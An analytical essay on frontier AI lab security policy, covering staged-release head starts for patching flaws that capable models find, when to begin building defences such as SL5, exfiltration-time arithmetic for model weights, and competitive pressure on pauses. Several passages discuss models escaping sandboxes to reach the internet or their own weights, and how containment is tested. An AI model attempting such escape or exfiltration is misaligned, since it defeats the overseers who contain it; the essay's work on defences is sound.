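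A head start of 4 weeks is too short, since the exploit still comes first on average. A head start of about 11 weeks makes the race between patch and exploit even. But users in this model take another 9 weeks to install the patch everywhere, so they aren't fully protected until around week 19. Landolt and colleagues include attackers who work backwards from a shipped patch, but the table leaves them out.

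For two flaws, the paper finds that the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Giving both sides better models achieves much less. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's total losses fall by only 4%, because a better model doesn't make users install patches sooner.

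The finding that some head start is best is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be. The probabilities come from GPT-5.1, which estimated them from benchmark results while playing five security experts. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases. However, the best length depends on an assumed cost of delay, and it halves to about 12 weeks when there is one flaw instead of two.

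A lab also can't guarantee the head start it chooses, because it ends if someone steals the weights or someone else publishes an equally good model. A 168-day head start from April 2026 would have lasted until at least mid-September. But GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers put in the same class as Mythos Preview, was available with open weights in August. If they are right, attackers could use a comparable model after about four months.

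A long head start is wasted if nobody ships the fixes. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November, so the head start was too short for those flaws, whatever the theory recommends. A lab planning a staged release should therefore count how many fixes have been deployed before it opens access, and help maintainers with patches as well as sending them lists of flaws.

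The same idea works inside a lab, where the security team could run a new model in isolation and fix the flaws it finds before other staff get access. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be long enough to do this for the company's own code, where it controls every step of a fix, but it would be too short for many flaws in other people's software, such as Copy Fail. Until the official fix arrived, a lab would have to patch such a flaw itself or isolate the affected machines.

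### When security work has to start

Some defences take years to build, so a lab that waits for a dangerous model before starting will be late. The rule is simple subtraction:

latest start = date the ability arrives − time needed to build the defence

Since it is uncertain when a dangerous ability will arrive, a cautious lab should use an early estimate instead of the most likely one. Suppose forecasters see a 10% chance of the ability arriving by January 2028 and a 50% chance by January 2029, and the defence takes two years to put in place. A lab that accepts a 10% risk of being late has to start work on the defence in January 2026. Starting a year later would raise that risk to 50%.

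A lab can also apply the rule to test results, without forecasting a date. If ability doubles every *d* months and the defence takes *L* months, work has to start when models reach this share of the dangerous level:

share = 2^(−L/d)

| Time to build the defence | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59% | 41% | 25% |
| 1 year | 35% | 17% | 6% |
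| 2 years | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Suppose a lab decides that a model would be too dangerous for its present defences once it could manage tasks that take an expert 160 hours, about a month's work. If the length of the tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, the central estimate, the lab would have to start work on any defence that takes two years to build when models could manage tasks of about five hours. Models had probably passed that point by April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more in the AI Security Institute's suite.

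Google DeepMind already sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may cross a level before the next full assessment. That margin covers the time between tests, which is much shorter than the time it takes to design a chip or put up a shielded building. A lab whose defences take that long to build needs a second, earlier alert threshold.

Under this rule, SL5 may come too late. The task force behind the draft standard wants labs to have it as an option by 2028 or 2029. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. States would then have their strongest reason yet to steal a model.

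If that AI arrived in July 2027, a lab that reached SL5 in January 2028 would be six months late, and one that reached it at the end of 2029 would be two and a half years late. The first version of the standard came out in March 2026, 22 months before the earlier date and 45 months before the later one. For a lab to reach SL5 by July 2027, that version would have had to come out by September 2025 on the faster schedule, or by October 2023 on the slower one.

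The forecast could easily be wrong. If the AI came in mid-2029 instead, a lab that met the 2028 date would be ready in time, and one that took until the end of 2029 would be too late. But a lab that waits to see which forecast is right loses time it needs for construction.

A lab that has missed the starting date can still postpone the model, restrict what it may do, or install weaker protections that take less time, such as a tighter limit on outbound data. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would close about a quarter of a six-month gap, but attackers' tools would keep improving, by about 23% over those six weeks at the central rate. A pause postpones the danger from the lab's own next model but does not protect against models that other people already have.

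### Thresholds or measured exposure

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds depend only on the model's capabilities, so they are the same for a well-defended lab and a poorly defended one. The decision to train or release a model could instead depend on the lab's measured exposure, such as how many exploitable flaws lie between the model and the internet, or how long staff take to contain an intrusion.

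Fixed thresholds for cyber ability are also hard to define. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that conditions change as people discover new flaws and patch old ones. For example, OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on "hardened" systems. If defenders harden those systems further, an unchanged model could stop being Critical, just as an unchanged lab can lose a security level when attackers improve.

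Time to contain an intrusion is one of the easier measures to turn into a rule. The amount a thief can copy before the lab stops them is

data lost = outbound rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

The table applies this to 2 terabytes of weights. The first row uses the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop a run in September 2026. The other rows combine OpenAI's 15-minute detection time with its current 35-second cut-off.

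| Outbound limit | Time from start to stop | Share of the weights lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second | 2.5 hours | All |
| 1.25 gigabytes per second | About 16 minutes | 58% |
| 4 megabytes per second | About 16 minutes | 0.2% |

A lab could refuse to train a more capable model until this share is below 1% in exercises. It could meet the limit by detecting intruders sooner, stopping them faster or lowering the outbound rate. A skilled thief may avoid detection for much longer than 15 minutes, so the exercises need mock attackers who are good at hiding.

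Counts of open flaws are more likely to mislead, because they include only the flaws that the lab's scanner can find. A lab whose next training run depends on a low count also has a reason to search less thoroughly. Outsiders can't easily check the count, because attackers could use the list of unfixed flaws if they stole it. Model thresholds are easier to check, since an outside evaluator can test a model without seeing the lab's network.

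A lab could use both kinds of rule. Tests of ability can show years ahead when to start building a defence, and measured exposure can show whether that defence is good enough to proceed. Before first running a new model, the lab might require that its strongest existing model and an outside team have both tried to reach the internet or the weights from the sandbox, and that it has closed every route they found. It would repeat this for each new model, so the rule would still apply to models above the highest ability threshold.

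Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for something close to this after the August pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, she argued that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet a safety bar, not impose a fixed delay. A 14-day wait is easy to announce and check, but the lab's fixes might take three days or two months.

### Whether a lab that slows alone only loses ground

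The most common objection to such rules is that competitors won't follow them. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its unconditional commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

The AI Futures Project gave the objection some support in its response to Anthropic's announcement of 30 November, estimating from a model that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Axios made a similar point about August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or research without stopping.

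One reply is that a security pause can be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow the rest of the world, because a lab also loses its lead if a rival steals its weights. Suppose a lab is six months ahead. A six-week pause shortens that lead by about 1.4 months, while a theft eliminates it. If the lab cares only about its lead, a six-week pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points, while a two-week pause has to lower it by only 8. Short pauses to fix a known weakness could meet that test. Longer ones probably need another justification, such as the harm that a theft or an escape would do to other people.

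A pause often sets a lab back less than its length suggests. OpenAI kept running smaller experiments while its largest training run was on hold, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its delay. A lab that starts its security work early enough may not need to pause.

Labs can also promise to slow down if others do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

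The conditions labs set can lower standards as well as raise them. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for model weights than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. One careless developer could therefore give both companies grounds to lower their standards. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

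Such exceptions make sense for some risks and not for others. If anyone can download an equally capable model, releasing another one with filters adds little danger, and a thief gains little from stealing it. The exceptions aren't justified for a model that is well ahead of the open ones. A competitor's carelessness also doesn't make a lab's own sandbox harder to escape. A lab could reasonably consider competitors when it decides on release, but it should base its containment rules for training and testing on what its own model might do.
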